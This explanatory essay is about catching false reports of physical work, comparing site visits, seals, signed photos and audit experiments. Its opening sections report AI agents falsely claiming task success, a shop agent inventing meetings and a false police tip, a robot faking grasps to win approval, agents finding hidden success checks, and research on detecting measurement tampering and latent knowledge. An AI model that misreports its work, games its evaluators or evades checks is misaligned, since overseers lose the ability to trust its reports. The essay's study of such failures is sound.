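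The researchers then tested whether the agents could have known their reports were false. They gave a fresh copy of a model the final images that the agent had already received, without the history of the attempt. This judge recognized 70.2% of Claude's false reports and 80.9% of GPT-6 Astra's as false. In the GPT-6 Astra comparison, the judge and the agent were the same underlying model with different context, so an inability to interpret the images can't explain most of those false reports. Claude reported success without looking again in 69.7% of its false reports, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 92.1%. These figures cover only false reports, so they don't show how many real successes the judge would have rejected.

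Checking each movement did little to improve the final report. Bai and colleagues added automatic checks after every grasp and placement. These checks agreed with human labels for 97.3% of grasps and 80.0% of placements. In a smaller comparison, they reduced the share of failed attempts reported as successes only from 87.5% to 81.2%. A robot can pick up and put down every object correctly and still leave them in the wrong arrangement.

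The lower rates come from *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which used 25 other simulated tasks. Some failed attempts reached a time or action limit before the agent could report anything. Among the rest, GPT-6 Astra falsely reported success in 3 of 17 (18%) and Claude Opus 5 in 24 of 50 (48%). GPT-6 Astra's rate is still far below its 70.9% in the other study. The tasks, cameras and controls all differed, and agents in *CodeActionBench* also had to state whether they had succeeded when they stopped, which may have prompted some of them to think about it. A model's rate of false reports can therefore change with the set-up, so a company that measures it in one set-up can't assume it will hold in another.

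An agent's stated confidence may not show whether its report is accurate. In one example from *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), an agent that had to close a door and then sit down sat while the door was still open, and was 99% sure that sitting was progress. Another, told to eat bread, ate an eggplant, inferred that the bread was gone, and was 96% sure it had made progress. These are selected failures and aren't typical.

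Agents may sometimes falsely report success without having judged whether the task is done. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) found that agents sometimes reported success after making no progress. They may have misjudged the situation, or they may have reported success just to end the task. Their behavior alone doesn't show which explanation is right, but the two call for different remedies. An agent that reports success just to end a task might improve if it had an easy way to report failure.

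### A shop and a police tip

Deployed AI agents have reported events that never happened. In early 2025, Anthropic let an agent running on its Claude model manage a small shop in its San Francisco office, with help from the company Andon Labs. *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the agent described a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. When someone questioned this, the agent said it had gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the family in *The Simpsons*, to sign a contract. The next day it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

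These claims were obviously false because the agent had no body. It also told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, which was a more dangerous error because the instruction sounded ordinary.

Anthropic ran a second phase of the experiment with newer models. In December 2025 it reported better business results, which it credited partly to procedures that made the agent look up prices and delivery times before promising them. A version of the shop in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom still had trouble with physical facts. The columnist Joanna Stern wrote that month that a colleague had searched beside the machine for cash because the agent said it had left some there. The agents also clearly went along with the context they were given when reporters used fake company documents to persuade them to give products away.

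In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic disclosed the case that October in a report on unintended actions during its evaluations and internal use, which had also affected other real websites. According to Fortune (October 2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

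A police officer who reads a tip would normally assume that somebody saw or heard something. The same assumption could mislead a reviewer who reads an AI's claim that "the technician confirmed that the valve is closed". For claims like this, a reviewer should first ask for the record of the check. If there isn't one, a better model for reading images won't help.

### Trained on how things look

The classic example of the remaining cause involves a robot hand. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind were training simulated robots with human feedback. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the clip in each pair that looked closer to the goal. One model learned to predict these choices, and the robot's control software learned to make movements that the model would score highly.

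OpenAI's *Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The people judging the clips had a single view and couldn't easily tell how far away the hand was. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

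Training made movements that won approval more common. Approval depended only on the video, where a hand in front of an object looked as good as a hand around it, so nothing in the training favored a real grasp over an apparent one. The software didn't need any notion of deceiving people to learn the apparent grasp.

Suppose reviewers grade an AI system's roof reports by comparing them with photographs. For a roof with hidden rot, the report "no damage" would get a good grade. A system that inferred the rot, perhaps from the building's age and heating records, and reported it would get a bad grade. Over many such cases, training would favor reports that match what reviewers can see in the photographs. Visiting some of the roofs before grading would reduce this incentive, provided the visitors could find the rot.

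None of the recent robot studies shows that this is why agents report success falsely. A tendency to agree with the context or to end tasks with "done" could produce the same results. But the possibility matters because such errors would be concentrated where reviewers can't detect them, even by comparing the reports with the records.

### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, turned this concern into a research problem. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond by operating the doors, locks and other machinery of a vault. The owner watches through a camera. The system predicts what the camera will show after each sequence of actions it considers, and chooses one whose video the owner would approve of.

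Some sequences protect the diamond, while in others a thief takes it and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The video looks equally good either way. But to predict the video accurately, the system may have to keep track of the thief, the picture and the missing diamond. If so, the information the owner wants, called *latent knowledge*, is somewhere in the system's internal calculations. The problem is how to get the system to report it.

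An obvious approach is to train a *reporter*, an extra component that reads the internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would supply the correct answers for cases that they understand. The difficulty is that at least two kinds of reporter would do well in training:

- A *direct translator* answers according to what the system has worked out about the diamond.
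- A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that answer.

The two give the same answer whenever the person is right. They differ only when the video would fool the person, who then can't supply the correct answer for training. Any mistaken answers that get into the training data favor the human simulator, because it reproduces them. The finished system may therefore report what the camera shows even though its calculations also represent the theft.

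Adding cameras or other sensors often exposes false reports and makes tampering harder, but it doesn't guarantee that a report is true. A second camera would have exposed the robot hand, and moisture sensors exposed the rot in Reno. But a human simulator trained with ten cameras would learn to predict what a person with ten cameras would believe, so it would still give the wrong answer about any theft that fooled all ten. A system that searches for actions with good-looking results could also find ones that affect every camera, if that is easier than protecting the diamond. The theorem by Friedl and colleagues, about training on feedback alone, suggests the same conclusion.

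More camera views also help only if the AI system reconciles them. In another FailBench example, a robot failed to pick up some grapes. In one view they seemed to be in its grip, but the other two showed them still on the table. The model received all three views and still reported that the robot had succeeded.

The diamond problem describes a possible worst case and doesn't establish that an ordinary roof-reading model contains information it fails to report. Often the model won't have the missing information at all. For example, a model whose input shows only the top of the Reno roof has no information about the rot underneath.

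### Detecting measurement tampering

Roger and colleagues built a benchmark for a version of the problem. It has four text datasets, including their toy vault with its measurements of shine, hardness and description. Each dataset has a *trusted* part, where the measurements always match the truth, and an *untrusted* part, where they may not. When every measurement passes, a case is a *real positive* if the desired outcome has occurred and a *fake positive* if it hasn't. The task is to distinguish the two without knowing the truth about any untrusted case during training.

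To make the vault data, the researchers wrote 29 templates for simple actions and 76 for harder ones that can involve tampering, then combined them at random into short programs. The training data has 5,000 trusted cases and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted cases, 40% are real positives and 10% are fake, so anyone who believed three passing measurements among them would be wrong one time in five.

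Another set contains stories GPT-4 wrote about an AI system with a profit target. An auditor checks a bank's website, telephones the bank and analyzes the transactions. In some stories the system plans to deceive the auditor, for instance by forging a copy of the bank's website. GPT-4 also judged whether each plan would meet the profit target, so the ground truth is a model's opinion. A third set uses deliberately artificial puzzles about editing text, and the fourth is about computer programs that may pass their tests without being correct.

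A detector gives each case a score *s*, and the researchers rate the detector by:

*AUROC = the probability that s(real positive) > s(fake positive)*

They calculated this over random pairs of one real and one fake positive. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. For comparison, they trained a model on the true answers, which shows roughly how well a detector could do.

The simplest method is to train a model on the measurements, but that model tends to learn whether the measurements will pass rather than whether the diamond is there. Better methods use other clues, such as disagreement between measurements. In 15% of the untrusted vault cases, some measurements pass and others fail, which never happens in the trusted data and can be a sign of failed tampering. A *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, can learn what those cases have in common and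 then look for the same signs in cases where every measurement passes. These techniques beat simple baselines on most of the four datasets but didn't reach the best possible performance.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained language models to answer questions wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it. A separate method that looked for unusual internal activity detected the untruthful answers with an AUROC of 0.95. So a model's internal activity can reveal the right answer when its output is wrong. But the researchers had planted the errors, and the questions weren't about photographs or buildings.

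Agents can also discover how to bypass a check without anyone intending them to. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) cites a study in which agents located a hidden success check within a single session, and recommends that researchers keep such checks out of agents' reach and publish how often agents falsely claim to have completed a task.

### How many visits a detector could save

Suppose 10,000 sites pass every remote check, but 100 of the passes are fake. Without a detector, finding 90 of the fakes would take about 9,000 site visits. With a detector, inspectors could visit only the most suspicious sites. If the detector's scores for real and fake passes follow bell curves of equal width, a good detector, with an AUROC of 0.95, would reduce the number of visits to about 1,560, and a mediocre one, with an AUROC of 0.80, would reduce it to about 5,400.

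The saving applies only to fakes that leave a trace in the model's internal activity. If a homeowner sends a convincing photograph of someone else's roof, the model may have no information that anything is wrong. The reviewer also needs access to that internal activity, which a customer who buys finished roof scores may not have.

Somebody must also measure how well the detector works, which is hard to do without visits. To be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of fakes, a tester would need to see it catch 29 out of 29. If only 1% of passing sites are fake, finding 29 takes about 2,900 random visits on average. That is more than the 1,560 visits needed to use the detector once, though the testing is worthwhile if the result holds for many rounds. It may not hold after the model is updated or people change how they cheat.

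The tester could avoid most of those visits by staging the fakes, much as the methane researchers released gas on purpose. Staged tests are worth doing, but they show only that the detector catches the tricks the tester thought of. It may do badly on other tricks, as the specialized judges in FailBench did on unfamiliar data.

Physical sites do have one big advantage over the imaginary vault. Roger and colleagues assume that nobody can obtain the truth about an untrusted case, because the case is too hard for people to understand. An inspector who visits a roof can usually establish whether a suspicious pass is real, and the answer can help to train the detector as well as test it. Some visits should go to sites that the detector considers genuine, since any false passes it misses will be among them.

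## How site visits catch and deter faked evidence

A homeowner can deceive an insurer with an unaltered photograph of someone else's roof. The insurer could respond by sending more inspectors, or it could make the record harder to fake, for instance by accepting only photographs from a camera it controls. If such protection worked well enough, reviewers could rely on records even from people with a reason to cheat. Nuclear inspectors, who have to guard against cheating by governments, have taken this idea furthest.

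### Seals on nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material from civilian sites to weapons. Its inspectors put seals on containers, doors and cranes before they leave. The IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards* explains that each metal seal has unique markings inside, which the agency records before use. Tampering changes the markings, so the agency checks them when the seal comes back. Inspectors can check fiber-optic seals without removing them.

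The IAEA says it monitors sites between visits with more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors. The newer cameras have backup batteries and sit in containers that reveal tampering. Some systems send their data to the agency in real time, so inspectors don't have to stay at a reactor throughout a refueling that takes weeks. These images are far better protected than a homeowner's photograph because the agency supplies the camera and anyone who interferes with it should leave a trace.

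Inspectors still have to visit sites to check the seals. In 2021 they verified about 27,900 seals, and the core group that regularly travels to sites numbers only about 275, according to the IAEA. If a seal is intact, one visit can cover the whole period since the last one, which saves a lot of recounting. Visits are still frequent, though. The agency carried out 3,011 verification activities in the field in 2018 (World Nuclear News, *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*) and more than 3,000 in 2024 (Nuclear Engineering International, *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*). Inspectors gave as little as two hours' notice for some of the 2018 visits.

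The IAEA is extending remote monitoring where it can. Its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that the agency approved routine remote data transmission at reactors in the United Arab Emirates. The report also calls both advanced technology and better randomization "key" to effective inspection.

Nuclear arms control verification has a good record. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure by its strongest version, which combines self-reporting, surveillance and inspections, including inspections of suspicious sites that a country hasn't declared. However, there have been few known attempts to cheat it, and any undetected ones wouldn't be in the record. An earlier version concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones, since measures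 such as sealing declared containers can't reveal an undeclared building.

Iran shows how much the agency's conclusions depend on access. Inspectors have not reached key Iranian nuclear sites since Israel and the United States attacked some of them in June 2025. In January 2026 the agency told Iran that without declarations, reports and access it could not conclude that no declared material had been diverted, according to the IAEA (2026). It stopped all field verification there the next month, and in October its head was still asking for access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). An agency report quoted in PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* describes a "loss of continuity of knowledge". Restoring access would let inspectors measure what is there now, but would not by itself tell them what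 happened while they were away.

### Signed photographs

A *digital signature* is the nearest equivalent to a seal for a photograph. The camera uses a secret key to compute a code from the image file and attaches the code to the file. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the file came from a camera holding that secret key and hasn't changed since. An industry standard, C2PA, also lets the file carry a signed history of its origin and edits. An insurer that accepted only signed photographs could reject most images straight from an AI image generator.

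People have already used such images, or been accused of it. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Airbnb host in New York had claimed about £12,000 from a guest for damage to an apartment. The guest pointed out that a cracked coffee table looked different between photographs and argued that someone had altered them. Airbnb first sided with the host, then refunded the guest after the newspaper intervened. In late December 2025 a customer in Austin, Texas, complained that a DoorDash driver had marked an order as delivered and submitted an AI-generated picture of it at his front door. DoorDash removed the driver's account, according to TechCrunch.

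Like the complaints about roofs, both disputes arose because the person who stood to lose had seen the real thing. They show that convincing fakes are easy to make, but not how common such fakes are.

A valid signature proves where a file came from, but the photograph can still mislead. An owner can take a properly signed photograph of a neighbor's roof. Signed coordinates would make that harder, but a contractor could still stage the scene at the right address or photograph only the good side. Signing can also fail. In September 2025, Nikon suspended its signing service after a photographer showed that one of its cameras could attach a valid signature to an inauthentic image.

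### Sensors that have to agree

Requiring several sensors to agree also protects against faked evidence. Suppose a forger can fool each of three sensors in 10% of attempts. If the sensors are independent, the forger fools all three in 0.1% of attempts. But if all three send their readings through the same gateway, and the forger can take over the gateway in 5% of attempts, the overall success rate is at least 5%. Adding a fourth sensor to the same gateway would barely lower that rate.

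Drasar (2022), in *Perception of the Environment*, makes this point about software agents that defend computer networks. Drasar also notes that redundant sensors cost money and use power, and mentions an alternative called *active probing*, which means doing something to the environment and checking the response. At a pumping station, a reviewer could order a pump to start at a random moment and see whether the flow, sound and power readings all change. Someone replaying old data would have to react in time. This works for machinery but not for a roof, which doesn't respond to anything a remote reviewer can do.

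### How many visits find a fake

Protection leaves some chance of a fake getting through, so the reviewer needs to know how many visits would expose one. Suppose a contractor files *N* reports, *d* of which are false, and inspectors visit *n* sites at random. Each false report escapes with a probability of about 1 − *n*/*N*, so all of them escape with a probability of about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. If the reviewer will accept a probability *b* of finding none, the number of visits required is:

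*n = N(1 − b^(1/d))*

The *detection probability*, the chance of finding at least one false report, is then 1 − *b*. For 500 reports and a detection probability of 95%:

| False reports among 500 | Visits needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 475 |
| 5 | about 225 |
| 10 | about 130 |
| 25 | about 57 |
| 50 | about 29 |

The formula slightly overstates the number because each visit to an honest site leaves fewer sites where the fakes could be. For ten false reports, the exact number is 129.

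Random visits usually expose someone who cheats often but rarely someone who cheats once. The 300 random visits that measured the AI system's average error on 10,000 roofs would have a 95% chance of finding at least one fake if there were 100, but only a 26% chance if there were ten. With 130 visits, inspectors would on average uncover two or three of the ten, and would have to find the rest by following up the first discovery, for example by checking every other report from the same contractor or camera.

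All of this assumes that a visitor recognizes a fake on sight. If a visitor does so with probability *s*, the number of visits has to be divided by *s*. At 80%, finding at least one of ten fakes takes about 162 visits instead of 130. For a single fake, the formula gives 594 visits, but there are only 500 sites, so even visiting every site once wouldn't give a 95% chance of finding it. Reaching 95% would require better-trained visitors or permission to open things up.

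### Making cheating unprofitable

Deterring a fake can take far fewer visits than finding one. Suppose a false report gains the cheat *g* if nobody visits and costs them *F* if somebody does. With a visit probability of *p*, the average profit from cheating is (1 − *p*)*g* − *pF*. This falls to zero when:

*p = g / (g + F)*

If a cheater gains $1,000 from an undetected fake and loses $9,000 when caught, cheating stops being profitable once the chance of a visit reaches 10%. For 500 reports, that means 50 visits, compared with the 475 needed to be 95% confident of finding a single fake.

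When visits miss some fakes, the probability of a visit needed to deter cheating becomes *g* / (*s*(*g* + *F*)), where *g* is the gain from cheating, *F* is the penalty beyond returning that gain, and *s* is the share of fakes a visitor recognizes. If *F* is nine times *g*, a visitor who recognizes half the fakes has to visit 20% of sites, and one who recognizes fewer than 10% can't deter cheating even by visiting every site. If a cheater who is caught only has to return the money, *F* is zero, and cheating is profitable unless every site gets a visit that is certain to detect a fake.

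The condition also assumes that people know the odds of a visit and calculate whether cheating is worthwhile. People who overestimate those odds will cheat less than the condition predicts, and people who have never heard of anyone being visited will cheat more.

Game theorists call this kind of contest an *inspection game*. A reviewer who finds no fakes for a year will be tempted to cut the visits, which makes cheating profitable again. As with the roofs, a $200 visit that could avoid a $5,000 loss is worth its cost only if at least 4% of reports are false. In equilibrium, about 4% of reports are false and the reviewer visits 10% of sites. Doubling the penalty would reduce the number of visits but leave the share of false reports at 4%, because that share depends only on the cost of a visit and the loss it could avoid. To lower the share, the reviewer has to commit to visiting more than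 10% of sites and keep doing so even when the visits find nothing.

### Publish the rate but hide the schedule

Visiting every tenth site gives an average visit probability of 10%, but anyone who learns the order knows which nine of every ten sites are safe to fake. The chance of a visit has to be high enough to deter faking at each site, given what the cheat knows. So the reviewer should announce the rate, since a secret rate can't deter anyone, and pick the sites at random after the reports are in. If the reviewer picks them earlier, everyone who can see the list has to be trusted, including any AI system that helps schedule the visits.

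Keeping the date of a visit secret matters less when the condition being inspected is hard to change. A contractor who used too little gravel in a road can't easily fix it the day before an audit. But a factory can turn on its pollution filters for an inspection and turn them off afterward. The FDA's surprise visits are meant for factories that could also hide problems temporarily if warned.

### Penalties for an AI system

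An AI system has no money to lose, so a fine can work only through the company that operates it. The company could lose its payment, its contract, or its right to have reports accepted without a visit. Removing that right is probably the most practical penalty, because it doesn't require proof that anyone meant to deceive. The FRA's waiver works like this when it makes a railroad return to full visual inspections. The penalty should also apply when the company didn't know about the false reports, or the company will have a reason not to look for them.

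If the results of visits feed into a system's training, the same arithmetic applies to its training score. Suppose an honest report of failure scores zero, while a false report of success gains 1 point if nobody visits the site and loses 9 if somebody does. Training will then favor false reports on average if fewer than 10% of sites are visited. At a higher rate, false reports no longer score better on average, but the system could still learn to report falsely at the sites where visits are rarest, if anything in its input distinguishes them.

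Switching off the copy that produced a false report achieves little if the same model reports on every other site. A confirmed fake should instead lead to more frequent visits to every site that model version has judged.

### Digging up village roads

Few experiments have tested whether visits deter false records of physical work, but a very good one was done in Indonesia. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 villages on Java that were each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical village received about $8,800 and had to account for all of it. People, rather than AI systems, made all the claims and judgements in the study.

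Normally a village had about a 4% chance of an audit by the government's development auditors. Olken randomly chose 283 villages to be told, before building began, that an audit was certain. He assigned whole subdistricts at a time, because officials in one village might worry about auditors visiting a neighboring village. The auditors would check the accounts, inspect the road and read their findings aloud at a village meeting.

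To find out how much the villages had really spent, Olken sent separate teams of engineers without telling the villagers in advance. The engineers dug ten square holes, 40 centimeters across, at random points along each road and measured the layers. They also surveyed local prices and wages. Some material is always lost even when nobody cheats, for instance when sand blows off a truck, so the researchers built four short test roads to measure this loss.

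In villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit, 27.7% of the reported spending on the roads' main items was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit. Including culverts, retaining walls and similar work, the figures were 29.1% and 19.9%. Most of Olken's estimates put the reduction at about eight percentage points, though one for the roads alone was only 4.8 points and could have been due to chance. The engineers took their measurements before the final round of audits, and villages that had also been audited during construction did no better than the rest. This suggests that expecting a visit reduced theft more than the auditors' corrections did.

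The villages had reported prices honestly, and all the missing money came from inflated quantities. Anyone can ask a supplier what gravel costs, but checking how much gravel is in a road means digging it up. A reviewer looking for false entries in a record should probably start with whatever is hardest to check.

Even in villages that were certain to be audited, almost a fifth of the money was unaccounted for. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of villages, but mostly procedural faults, such as missing receipts, that wouldn't prove theft. Officials caught stealing were rarely prosecuted, and more often had to return the money in public. In the deterrence condition, *p* was 1, but *s* and *F* were small. The audits seemed to work best where the village head faced an election within two years and so had more to lose. Missing spending there fell to an estimated 6%.

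The auditors' scores for paperwork were related to how much money was missing, but their scores for the physical work were not detectably related to it. Perhaps a finished surface looks much the same over a thick layer of rock as over a thin one, so visitors would have needed to dig to tell the difference.

Olken also tested whether villagers could do the checking, since they were already on site. Sending hundreds of invitations raised attendance at meetings about the accounts by roughly 40%. The invitations reduced the money missing from wages but not from materials, which made up about three-quarters of the cost. Villagers had a strong reason to object if their own pay went missing, but nobody in particular lost out when the gravel was thin.

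### Checking the auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat already required visits to polluting factories, but the factories chose and paid the visitors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator on all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

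- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees (about $900) in the first year. Plants under the usual system reported paying about 24,000, which was often less than it cost to take the measurements.
- Engineers from independent colleges re-measured a random 20% of the readings, without warning and typically within a couple of weeks.
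- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to these *back-checks* earned more.

Under the usual system the auditors' reports were largely fiction. For particulate matter, an air pollutant, they put only 7% of plants over the legal limit, while back-checks put 59% over it. The auditors favored readings just below the limit, as the share of readings between 75% and 100% of it shows:

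| | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Usual system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

A remote reviewer could have noticed this clustering, and software finds such patterns easily. But factories might have produced it innocently by spending just enough on filters to meet the limit, an explanation that the back-checks ruled out.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the usual system falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The reforms cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and comparing each firm's own reports under the two systems gave similar results, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest auditors. Factories also responded to the more accurate reports by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than under the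 usual system, and the dirtiest plants had improved most.

The study by Duflo and colleagues is the best evidence that checking a random fraction of reports can make the others more truthful. But the researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much the back-checks contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. If factories still choose their auditors, an auditor can profit from a reputation for leniency even when it expects back-checks. A company that lets building owners or contractors pick the person who photographs the site has the same problem, and random visits alone may not solve it.

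### When extra inspections did little

A second experiment, run in Gujarat at the same time, had less encouraging results for random visits. It covered 960 plants, and the regulator's own staff made extra inspections at 481 of them. Each of those 481 was due one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each of the next three quarters, according to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary from J-PAL, a network of researchers who run such trials. This more than doubled the number of inspections.

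Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, found that the plants complied only slightly more often. The random inspections found fewer extreme polluters than inspections of plants the inspectors chose themselves. When inspectors chose, they visited half the plants less than once a year, but might visit the ones they expected to be dirtiest ten times. The researchers estimate that inspections targeted in this way reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That figure comes from simulations with a model fitted to the experiment, so it is less certain than the direct results. They also found that the regulator had poor information about pollution, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

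Differences in the penalties help reconcile the two Gujarat results. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit. For a plant slightly over it, the penalty *F* was probably close to zero, so by the deterrence condition an extra visit would change very little. The back-checks, by contrast, targeted auditors who could lose pay, and perhaps future work, over an ordinary false reading.

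Targeting also seems to help in American workplace inspections. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* reports that randomly assigned safety inspections led to 9% fewer serious injuries and illnesses over the next five years. It estimates that sending inspectors where a machine-learning model predicted the largest benefit could have averted 66% more injuries at the inspected workplaces. But the researchers could estimate those benefits only because some inspections had been random.

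Targeting is also weak against forgers who learn what looks suspicious and avoid it. Suppose inspectors can make 130 visits to 500 sites, ten of which have false reports that look perfectly normal. If every visit goes to a suspicious-looking site, inspectors will find none of the ten. If 80 visits go to the most suspicious sites and 50 go to a random sample of the other 420, they have about a 72% chance of finding at least one. That is less than the 95% from a fully random sample, but the 80 targeted visits make catching clumsier cheats much more likely. The 50 random visits give each of the other 420 sites about a 12% chance of a visit, just above the 10% needed for deterrence in the earlier example.

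### Better seals or more visits

Protecting the record and visiting the site can partly substitute for each other. If protection means that a cheat has to spend an extra amount *k* on each fake, whether or not anyone catches it, the visit probability that deters cheating falls to:

*p = (g − k) / (g + F)*

With the same gain of $1,000 and loss of $9,000, protection that adds $500 to the cost of a fake halves the required visit rate from 10% to 5%. For 500 reports, that saves 25 visits, or $5,000 at $200 a visit, so the protection is worth buying if it costs less than $10 a report. If it adds $1,000 or more to the cost of a fake, deterrence requires no visits, and only then could a record replace a visit. But if a contractor can still arrange a misleading scene for $50, the required rate falls only to 9.5%.

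The number to estimate is *k*, the cost of the cheapest way to mislead the reviewer, not the cost of breaking the signature. A company could estimate it by paying outsiders to try to fool its system at sites where it already knows the truth. Nuclear seals are probably expensive to fool and signed photographs of roofs much less so, but nobody seems to have published the comparison.

A field trial would show whether the estimate holds for people with real money at stake. It could randomly assign contractors to four groups, combining ordinary or protected records with a low or high rate of unannounced visits. Separate engineers would then examine a random sample of sites in each group, as Olken's did, without the contractors knowing in advance. If 5% of ordinary reports were false, the engineers would need to examine about 900 sites per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 2.5%.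 They would need more if each contractor's reports tended to be all honest or all false. The trial should run for at least a year, since people need time to find ways around a new camera and to learn from each other how often the inspectors actually come.
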